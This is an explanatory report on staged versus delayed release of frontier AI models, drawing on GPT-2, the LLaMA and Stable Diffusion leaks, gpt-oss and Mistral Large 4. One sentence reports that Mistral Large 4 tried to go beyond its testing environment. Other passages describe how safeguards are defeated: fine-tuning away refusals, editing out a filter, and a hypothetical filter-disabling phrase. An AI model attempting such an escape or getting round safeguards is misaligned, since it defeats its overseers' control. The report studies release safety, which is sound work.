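# Staged release of frontier AI systems, and how it differs from delayed release

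## What staged release is and how it differs from delay

Staged release and delayed release are two ways of holding back a new frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the limit of what such systems can do. OpenAI has used both. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts how the company released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms along the way. In July 2025, OpenAI was about a week from publishing a different model for anyone to download when its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The model came out on 5 August, roughly three weeks after the planned launch, as reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model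 in years* (Goldman, 2025). The public could try a small version of GPT-2 during its staged release, but had to wait until the delayed launch to use the later model.

In a staged release, a developer releases a model in planned steps, so that some outside users get it before others or get it in a reduced form. Each step, or stage, is a period in which a fixed group of users has a fixed form of access. A release condition is what must be true before the next stage opens. A delayed release postpones the date on which anyone outside the developer gets the model. For example, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in September 2026 that Meta had held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

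Staged release differs from delay in who can find faults. Only the developer's own staff can look for them during a delay, while in a staged release customers also run into them during ordinary work, as may a hostile user who has slipped past the vetting. Outside testers brought in before launch are a borderline case. They have access to the model, but usually to inspect it, and most people would still call the product unreleased.

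### What a developer can stage

GPT-2's release stages were based on model size. Most of the other things a developer can vary are settings on a service. With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers, so the developer decides who may log in and can gradually admit more people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, found seven developers that describe their release stages. Google describes starting with internal testing, then moving to trusted outside testers and then to a small part of the user base, "for example, Gemini Ultra users first". That example selects users by what they pay, so one step can both widen access and follow the price tier.

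A developer can also release a model's functions in stages. Solaiman notes that OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) that only answered queries. A developer can later add fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data. The API also lets the developer cap each user's requests and raise the cap later.

Developers can also vary the safeguards that limit misuse, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and account checks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted organisations on the same underlying model but lifted some safeguards for Mythos, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Developers can stage a release by location too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 began as a preview for partners based in the United States, although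 those partners' employees abroad could use it, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*.

The choice between hosted access and open weights matters more than any of these settings, because a developer can't take back open weights, the model's learned parameters, once they are published for download. A provider of hosted access can lower a cap or close an account the next day. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing research papers and a description of the architecture first, then an API or a web page for trying the model, then the weights once people understand its safety better. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025) quotes Altman's reason for the 2025 delay: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". That is a good reason for caution about weights, but it doesn't explain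 why the model had to be delayed, since OpenAI could have offered it as a hosted service first.

### Solaiman's scale and the 2024 catalogue

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ranked six release options from most closed to most open, based on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022. The first is a fully closed system, such as DeepMind's Gopher, which nobody outside the developer can use. The second is gradual or staged release. The third is hosted access, as with the image generator Midjourney, and the fourth is cloud-based or API access, as with GPT-3. The fifth is downloadable access, which lets people run the model themselves while the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data. In the sixth, the developer publishes everything, as the BigScience research community did with its language model BLOOM.

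More open release makes outside audits and research easier but control harder. Solaiman points out that a provider can revoke hosted access, track API users and limit their rate of requests. Downloaded models are hard to track, and their users can weaken or disable a content filter. A developer can separately choose to vet users on any route short of full openness, though vetting works badly for downloads because people who have the weights can pass them on.

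Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it describes a movement from one option to another, while the other five options describe what outsiders can do with a system at a given moment. Solaiman lists GPT-2 under staged release because of how it began, though she says it might count as downloadable today. Another of her examples, the image generator DALL·E 2, went from hosted access to an API in seven months. She defines staging as releasing a system in steps "over a predetermined amount of time". The intervals are for watching malicious actors and studying harms, but she also says that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A developer that fixes the interval in advance may therefore reach the next date before anyone has finished the research.

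*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) discusses two related ideas alongside the scale. Shevlane's "structured access" means supplying a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Seger and colleagues recommend staged and gated access for the most capable models instead of unrestricted release. The MAIAM paper objects that in all of these schemes the developer makes the decisions about its own interface, and it proposes that regulators administer access tiers.

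A more operational account comes from Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write safety standards. It has two entries on staging:

- **Staged release of model weights.** The developer first offers the model through an API, to trusted partners or to the public, and looks for dangerous capabilities. After this period, and perhaps more safety training, it publishes the weights if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk, which is risk to society at large.
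- **Gradual or incremental monitored release of model access.** The developer starts with a few selected deployers (organisations that build the model into their own services) and widens the group over time. The model stays on a hosted API at first, so the developer can update or shut down every copy if a problem appears.

The process in the entry on weights ends with an irreversible step, so developers need the findings before they take it. Under the entry on monitored access, a developer can notice a mistake and pull back. Gipiškis and colleagues describe measures without saying when to use them, and they list two problems with both entries. Early access to weights can lead to a leak, and the risk grows with the number of people who have them. Malicious users can also switch to a rival's equally capable model if it is released without restrictions. Staging is still useful despite these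 problems, but the rival's release limits what one careful company can prevent.

Regulators have taken up the idea too. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must reduce an unacceptable systemic risk to an acceptable level before they proceed, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists staging access among the measures they can use.

### Five questions for telling them apart

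News reports use "delay", "preview", "pause" and "limited release" loosely, and developers have reasons to prefer one word to another. Readers can work out what a term means in a particular case by asking five questions. Does anyone outside the developer have the model now? Has the developer planned a next stage? What would trigger that stage? Can findings from one stage change the next? Can the developer withdraw access?

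If nobody outside the developer has access to the model, that suggests a delay, or something even less related to staging. Outside access alone does not make a release staged. If findings from early users cannot change the next stage, the release only sets the order in which people get the model. Whether the model can be withdrawn determines how serious a wrong answer to the other questions would be.

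| | Outsiders have it now? | Next stage planned? | What opens it? | Can findings change it? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Yes, some users or a reduced form | Yes | A release condition | Yes, if the developer acts on them | Yes if hosted, no if open weights |
| Delayed release | No | A first release, with or without a date | More tests, a repair or a date | Only the developer's own findings | Nothing to withdraw |
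| Permanent restriction | Yes, vetted users | No | Nothing | No next stage to change | Yes, if hosted |
| Recall | No longer, or fewer of them | Sometimes | A repair or an official's consent | Yes | It has already done so |
| Cancelled release | No | No | Nothing | Only for later models | Nothing to withdraw |
| Postponed training | No, the model does not exist yet | Not necessarily | Training has to come first | Only findings on earlier models | Nothing to withdraw |

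Permanent restriction is the easiest of these to mistake for a stage. A trusted-access programme gives vetted organisations a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. It may look exactly like a limited preview, which is a first stage open only to users chosen by the developer or a government. The difference is whether the developer plans to widen access, and outsiders can only know that if the developer announces it. A preview is best treated as a restriction until the developer announces a next step.

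A recall takes access away from people who already had it. TechCentral reported that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US government order of 12 June 2026. Anthropic could do this because the models ran as a hosted service. If a developer then restores access to one group before another, that is a new staged release.

Cancellation and delay can be hard to tell apart on the day of the announcement. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Beaumont (2026) called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while AFP (2026) called it a cancellation in its headline, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*. Such a decision should be called a delay if the developer still intends to release that version, and a cancellation if it does not. The lack of a release date does not necessarily mean a cancellation,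 since the "indefinite" delay of July 2025 lasted about three weeks.

Postponing training is a delay at an earlier stage of development. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January and that the change did not affect the models already on sale. The later start may well lead to a later release, but there is not yet a finished model to withhold. Postponed training is easy to confuse with delayed release because companies announce them together. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported both the later training run and a pause in the general release of new advanced models, drawing on the same essay by Anthropic's chief executive.

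The same release can also be a stage for some people and a delay for others. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government, and put off the public launch. The Straits Times presented this as a deferral in *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, while Moon (2026) presented it as a launch in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Both headlines are accurate. The release as a whole was staged, because some outsiders had the model, but it was delayed for everyone else.

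### Reasons for staging, and conditions for the next stage

Developers usually give three safety reasons for staging. First, customer use reveals faults that tests miss. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US* quotes OpenAI as saying of GPT-5.6 that "no evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow". Second, early access gives people who repair software time to use the model before attackers have it. Third, an undiscovered fault can do less harm while few people have the model.

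Companies also stage releases for ordinary commercial reasons. A company short of servers can admit only as many users as they can handle. It can sell early access as part of a more expensive subscription. A restricted launch brings publicity, since people want to know what they are missing. A cloud company or large customer may have a contract that entitles it to the model first.

One release can have all of these reasons, so it is hard to predict what will happen next from the stated reason. The release condition is a better guide. An evidence condition depends on safety findings, such as a test result or a low rate of misuse, while a milestone condition depends on something else, such as new servers, a paying tier, a partner contract or a date. Suppose a developer hosts a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The developer plans to give access to fifty vetted security firms,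 then to paying subscribers, then to anyone who signs up, which is general availability. It could write the schedule in either of these ways.

| Stage | Opens on evidence | Opens on a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty security firms | Filters block at least 99% of a fixed set of attack requests | 1 March, the day of the launch event |
| Paying subscribers | Misuse stays below 1 in 10,000 sessions, and the developer has repaired every severe fault the firms reported | 1 April, when a new data centre starts up |
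| General availability | Outside testers spend a month attacking the filters and find no severe fault that remains open | 1 June, when a partner's exclusive contract ends |

Both versions give the model to the same users in the same order, and if all goes well the dates might be the same too. They differ when something goes wrong. Suppose that in mid-March one of the firms finds a phrase that switches the filters off. On the evidence schedule, subscribers wait until the developer has repaired the fault. On the milestone schedule, subscribers get the faulty model when the data centre starts up on 1 April, unless somebody at the company intervenes. Somebody may well do so, but the safety of the release then depends on that person's willingness to break a timetable that customers and investors have already seen.

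An evidence condition requires enough use to test it and a threshold set in advance. A developer that sees no misuse at all still needs about 30,000 sessions to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, even on the generous assumptions that sessions are independent and that it would notice every case. Fifty firms running twenty sessions a day each would take a month to reach that number. At that rate, a one-week preview for ten firms could not meet the condition. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a developer that publishes weights once it is "confident", which is an evidence condition, but outsiders have no way to check whether it has been met.

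A developer can also combine the two kinds of condition, and then the slower one sets the date:

$$t_{\text{open}} = \max(t_{\text{evidence}},\; t_{\text{milestone}})$$

If the model passes its safety tests in April but the servers arrive in June, the stage opens in June because of the servers. The developer can still truthfully say that it opened the stage only after the model had passed its tests. Outsiders cannot tell from the opening date which condition held the release back unless the developer publishes the evidence condition in advance and reports the day the model met it. An interval fixed in advance, as in Solaiman's definition, is also a milestone condition, even when the developer chose its length for the sake of safety research.

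## GPT-2: four model sizes over nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 without promising any further stages. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue an opening passage for a page or more in fluent English. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that about half of the model's attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. The model repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

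OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, along with a paper and the code for generating text, and withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. It knew some other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss what such models might do. It gave no dates beyond promising to discuss the strategy again in six months.

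By the definitions in the previous section, this was a restriction, because outsiders had a reduced form of GPT-2 and no announced next step. OpenAI first called it a "staged release" in May, when it published the second version. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the new term as a revision of the company's position.

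### The four releases and OpenAI's reasons

The versions differ in their number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. OpenAI at first undercounted the parameters, as it explains in the notes to its *gpt-2* code repository, so many accounts from 2019 give figures that are too low.

| Date in 2019 | Original count | Corrected count | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | 8% |
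| May | 345 million | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 762 million | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | 100% |

In May, OpenAI argued that the 355-million-parameter version carried more risk of misuse than the first but substantially less than the full model, and that many groups could already train something similar. It said it had also weighed factors such as how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, any evidence of real use, demand for beneficial uses and expert advice, but it set no threshold for any of them. The same day, it shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research. It also published about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting, so that anyone could study the output of versions they could not yet download.

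By August, OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use, and outsiders had built tools for completing computer code, correcting grammar and answering medical questions, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI judged that publishing the 774-million version would do more good than harm. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* added that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI planned to release the full model "in a few months", but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change the plan.

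OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives three reasons for publishing the full model in November. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available. Publishing the model would help people detect its output. OpenAI also wanted to finish its plan, even though other groups had released larger models since August, so that other developers would have "a test case of a full staged release process".

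### The reasoning behind staging by size

OpenAI released the weights of all four versions, so it couldn't take any of them back. Releasing the smaller models first still limited the harm from a mistake. If people had started using the 355-million version for fraud, OpenAI could still have withheld the two stronger models. OpenAI intended to use the time between releases to watch what people did with one version before deciding on the next.

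Watching for misuse of a small model before releasing a larger one works only if the small model's users behave as the larger model's users will. If spammers find the small version too incoherent to use, OpenAI will see no misuse from them, but it will learn little about how they would use a version that writes better. OpenAI more or less conceded this in November, when it wrote that people were more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable and coherent.

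Four research groups could test the full model while the public had only the smaller ones, which spared OpenAI from extrapolating between sizes on some questions. But the partners' laboratory tests measured what someone could do with the model, and only the public stages provided evidence of what people actually did.

### What researchers learned between releases

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In the results that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate a modern disinformation operation, a person generated the samples and periodically selected some to show. The 72% therefore measures GPT-2 with a human editor, which is probably the right test for propaganda but is less informative about fully automatic spam.

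In Cornell's later survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. This was the only published experiment that bore directly on whether to release the next size, and OpenAI said the results made the company "more inclined" to release the full model.

Detection went less well. In August, OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of generated text. Existing methods reached the low to mid 90s, and were less accurate on text from fine-tuned models. For the November release, OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from web pages in GPT-2's training data. It caught about 95% of the generated text. Text from larger models was harder to detect, but training on it made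 detectors more accurate and robust.

When few posts are machine-written, raising a detector's accuracy from 95% to 99.9% greatly reduces the share of its flags that are wrong. Suppose that 10,000 out of a million posts on a website are machine-written, and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of post. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about 84% of the posts it flags are human-written. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990, which reduces that share to about 9%. OpenAI concluded that its detector was not good enough to use alone and that moderators would also need human judgement and metadata (information about a text, such as which account posted it). It still published the detector, but acknowledged that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

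Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 models on four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They showed that extremists could use such models to produce synthetic propaganda for each position. Automatic detectors did poorly on the output, though the researchers thought a detector could still give an expert reasonable suspicion that someone was generating text.

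OpenAI also examined GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias. The analysis was qualitative, and the company said it was not comprehensive. Its main product was a model card, a short document that warns users about a model's known problems. A separate group at the University of Oregon was developing its own bias tests. OpenAI did not name a level of bias that would have held back a release.

While monitoring for misuse, OpenAI saw people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing but found no code, documentation or actual cases of misuse. It said it could not know of every threat. This limitation matters a lot with open weights because the developer has no logs of what people do with their copies, so OpenAI could find misuse only if the culprits talked about it or somebody else caught them.

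### Whether the findings affected the schedule

No published finding clearly changed the date or order of a release. The credibility survey came closest, since its results supported the final release, but OpenAI had already said in August that it planned to make that release within months.

The less reassuring results did not slow the releases. In August, OpenAI released a GPT-2 model and wrote in the same post that the evidence on persuasive synthetic text had made it more cautious about releasing language models. It had said that partners' findings could change its plan, and a partner then showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 for propaganda. OpenAI still released the full model, although detectors remained well short of the accuracy it had said they needed. There may have been good reasons for that, but because OpenAI set no threshold in advance, outsiders can't tell whether it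 weighed these findings and judged them tolerable or would have released the model regardless.

How OpenAI compared the credibility scores also made it unlikely to stop. It compared the full model with the version already public, a difference of 0.19 points. The larger increase, 0.65 points, was between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter versions, and OpenAI had already released the latter in August. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one can approve many small increases without asking whether the total is acceptable.

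A documented fraud or propaganda campaign that used the 774-million version might well have stopped or at least postponed the release. Otherwise, the work of other groups seems to have mattered more than the experiments. In May, OpenAI said that the "evolving replication landscape" had informed its decision. In November, it said it wanted to provide a complete test case, a reason that would have applied whatever the tests had found. In this report's terms, that reason is a milestone condition, alongside the evidence from Cornell.

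### The objections of 2019

Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Fortune (2025) recounts that OpenAI had demonstrated the full model to selected news outlets while withholding it from researchers at large. The coverage focused on the idea that the AI was too dangerous to release. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention behind a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the field would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. That explains why the company wanted to run the experiment in public, though it may also have enjoyed the attention.

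Others thought that secrecy would damage research. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, made this case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. In his view, people learned to doubt photographs because Photoshop was everywhere. Withholding GPT-2 would make them slower to learn to doubt text in the same way, he argued, and would stop researchers from building on OpenAI's work or checking its claims.

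Zhang also thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. OpenAI's best-known sample was a story about English-speaking unicorns. The prompt was so absurd that readers might overlook nonsense in the continuation, which gave the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He later softened this criticism because he had linked to the wrong set of raw samples, and the correct ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had picked out.

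The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* took the opposing side, arguing that Photoshop was a poor precedent because fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The two sides disagreed about what would make the public sceptical. If news reports and sample texts were enough, OpenAI could warn people without giving anyone the tool, and the headlines that critics called hype would help. Zhang believed that people needed to encounter the technology in things others had built with it, since few of them read research blogs.

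He was willing to accept a short delay, and he asked OpenAI to commit to publishing the full model on a specific date. A fixed date would have given researchers certainty, but the release decision would no longer have depended, even in principle, on evidence. An earlier post on the teaching site fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), was less sure whether OpenAI should release the model. It made a case for release because few people had yet made one, and agreed that judging the risk of misuse required people from several fields.

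### Two attempts to copy the full model

The most practical objection was that withholding GPT-2 wouldn't work, because others could train it themselves. An undergraduate working alone and a pair of master's students each tried to do so in 2019, with very different results.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google had given him free computing time, worth much more, through a research programme. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

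OpenAI then helped Leahy test his copy of GPT-2 using perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on the wider context, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. He wrote in his *Addendum* that his copy was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, though he thought he knew how to fix it. He decided against publishing it, partly because a skilled group might have used it as a shortcut to a better model. He also wanted to support a norm that researchers could hold something back for safety without others penalising them.

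In August, two master's students at Brown University succeeded where he had failed. They had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing, again donated by Google. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They published the full weights more than two months before OpenAI did. They argued that large language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text, so withholding them hurt defenders. OpenAI gave much the same reason for its own release in November.

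Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and still fell far short, so withholding the training code and details made copying harder. The Brown result suggests that this delayed copying by about six months. After that, anyone could download a model of GPT-2's full size, so OpenAI's remaining stages could offer very little protection. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

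### Grover, CTRL and other imitators

Some developers did follow it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a model in the style of GPT-2 that wrote news articles, and at first withheld its larger versions while they studied how to detect its output. In its follow-up, OpenAI also credits Hugging Face with adopting a similar approach, and notes that the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM, the same size as the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover.

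Salesforce took concerns about misuse seriously but released its full language model, CTRL, in one step in September 2019. The model was slightly larger than GPT-2. Before the release, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers. It also asked users to follow a code of conduct.

Coordination of this kind is easy to undermine by accident. The Brown students built their copy of GPT-2 on Grover's published code, much of which needed little change. The Grover team had held back its largest models, as OpenAI had, but its code still helped the students release a model as large as the one OpenAI was withholding.

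GPT-2 is tiny by later standards. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. By 2024, a developer could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Willison was commenting on an essay in which Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the GPT-2 decision and compared it to trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Clark concluded, in a passage quoted in *GPT2 five years on*, that it is better to advocate a few ideas that hold up in any future than to build policy around one very confident prediction of risk.

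## Open-weight models: hosted access first, download later

OpenAI published weights at every stage of GPT-2's release, so no stage could be undone. Some later developers have instead offered hosted access first and published the weights last, which lets them fix or withdraw the model until that point. This only works if the weights stay secret until the developer publishes them, and if the hosted stage reveals the faults that will matter once people can download the model.

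### What a developer loses when it publishes the weights

A developer that finds a fault after publishing the weights can offer a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and people exploiting the fault have the most reason to keep the old one.

Suppose a fault leads to ten harmful incidents a day. If the developer of a hosted model takes five days to find and repair it, there will be 50 incidents. If the model is open-weight and people use it for two years, there will be 7,300. The daily number would probably fall as users moved to newer models, but the developer couldn't make them move.

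A hosted stage is an imperfect test of how a model could be misused once people can download it. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers and do not come with the download. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a user can remove it by fine-tuning. Customers of a hosted service usually use the model with its filters on and can't change its weights freely, so low misuse at this stage may only mean that the filters work. To find out what a hostile user could do with the download, the developer has to switch off the filters and fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, or let trusted outsiders do so.

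### The Stable Diffusion and LLaMA leaks

In 2022, Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman, who cites the case as a reason to build leak prevention into staged releases.

Stability AI had announced a first release to researchers on 10 August and published the weights for everyone on 22 August, so the leak made them available only days early. But after the leak, the company could no longer keep the model out of circulation by cancelling the official download, even if hosted users reported a serious problem.

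A filter can do little once users have downloaded a model. The version Stability AI published included software that blanked out images it classed as sexual, but users could disable this filter by editing a few lines of code.

Meta's plan for LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, depended even more on secrecy. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced that it would give the weights to academics, civil society groups and other researchers whose applications it approved case by case, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, as Vincent (2023) reported in the Verge article *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*.

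Meta had announced no later stage for LLaMA, so this was a restricted release. After the leak, Meta continued to approve researchers and asked websites to remove copies, but anyone could now get the model without applying. The licence still deterred companies that worried about being sued, but it did not stop anonymous spammers.

Vetting could hardly have prevented this, since Meta sent the complete files to each approved applicant and had to trust every one of those applicants indefinitely. Solaiman thinks gating a download still has some value as an obstacle, but one recipient was enough to remove that obstacle for LLaMA.

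A model's size can also limit who uses it, since large models need expensive hardware. This gave little protection in LLaMA's case, because within days of the leak a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed most commercial uses. Meta had a commercial interest in getting other companies to build on its models, so the leak of the first LLaMA can't have been the only reason. But the leak had shown that approving applicants one at a time would not keep the weights among researchers.

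### OpenAI's fine-tuning test in 2025

OpenAI delayed its 2025 open-weight model twice and offered the public no hosted version in the meantime. In June, Sam Altman moved the release to later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. On 11 July, OpenAI postponed the release again for safety tests. In August, it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

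The most relevant of OpenAI's tests simulated a capable attacker who had downloaded the larger model. Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. It then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields:

- For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.
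- For cybersecurity, it trained the model to solve hacking challenges in which it had to find and exploit flaws in software.

OpenAI compared the results with the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. The policy requires stronger safeguards before a model at that level is released. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the High level in both fields. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than other developers' open-weight models on some biology tests but did not substantially advance what people could already do with open weights. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to publish.

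This was a better basis for an irreversible decision than anything OpenAI had for GPT-2, because the company tested the modified model that an attacker would use and set a threshold before it saw the results. Waiting to see whether hosted users misused the model would not have shown whether the modified version crossed that threshold.

The test covered only two fields, so it gives little evidence about fraud or harassment, where ordinary users of a hosted preview might have revealed more. It also measured only the best attack that OpenAI could devise in the summer of 2025. Attackers can apply later training methods and tools to the same weights, which OpenAI cannot withdraw. A careful developer would therefore want the model to fall well short of the threshold.

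The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of each GPT-2 size with the last, in that many small increases can add up to a large one. OpenAI's fixed threshold guards against this.

### Mistral Large 4: a three-week preview

In 2023, the French company Mistral released a language model with minimal moderation through a torrent link, which lets users download a file from one another instead of from a central server. Models shared this way are hard to remove from the internet. Ferra.ru's *Многомиллионный стартап выпустил «немодерируемого» чат-бота через торрент* reported that the model would engage with requests about ethnic cleansing, suicide and making banned substances. Critics objected that Mistral had not done a comprehensive safety evaluation before the release.

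Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", through its API on 6 October 2026, with the download to follow. According to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*, some cybersecurity experts and state authorities were to get a version with fewer safety barriers during the preview so that they could test its capabilities. This is a sensible use of a hosted stage, because a tester with fewer barriers is closer to the position of someone who has downloaded the model, although it is not the same as letting the tester fine-tune it.

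CNA gave 27 October as the date for the full release, while The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reported that the weights would arrive by the end of October. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*), two days after the date CNA gave but within the month.

It is less clear whether the release depended on safety evidence. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reported that the weights would follow "after security tests are complete". The tests could be completed without the model passing them, and the launch coverage mentions no result that would have made Mistral withhold the weights. There was already behaviour to investigate, as Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts. On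 this evidence, Mistral set a date as its milestone condition and tested the model while it waited. It may have had an internal threshold, but customers and governments had no way to know what it was.

The model also changed during the preview. Dotson (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* that the downloadable version had three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. The download came 23 days after the preview, so if the extra training began when the preview launched and took three full weeks, Mistral had about two days with the finished model before publishing it. Mistral could have tested intermediate versions, but findings from customers who used the preview apply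 only partly to the stronger model.

Cyber capability, which caused the most concern, seems to have changed less. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 50 on the Cyber Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Mistral reports 51% for the final version. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone could already download, scored 56, so an attacker did not have to wait for Mistral. However, the preview scored 82% against Xiaomi's 79% on one of the index's three tests, so it may have added some capability for particular tasks.

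### Safeguards and incentives after the download

According to news.at, Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the safeguards accordingly. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports the company's main figure, an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three sets of malicious requests, which Mistral says is the highest of any open model. The model therefore fails to refuse about one malicious request in 29. More importantly, the figure describes the model as Mistral supplied it, so a government can learn very little from it about what the model will do after an attacker has fine-tuned it.

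Mistral warns that its API's protections do not automatically transfer to models that customers run themselves, so those customers need to build their own protections. It also adjusts its safeguards using data from live monitoring, which it can do only for the service it hosts. A hospital that installs the model on its own servers gets more privacy but takes over responsibility for watching for misuse.

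The licence doesn't fill the gap, because it lets anyone fine-tune the model, which is the easiest way to remove refusals. It also allows commercial use, but offering the model as a service to others requires a separate commercial licence from Mistral, a restriction that protects Mistral's hosting business. Hardware is a more practical obstacle for now, since all the examples in the model's documentation use eight graphics processors, but a criminal group with some money could rent them.

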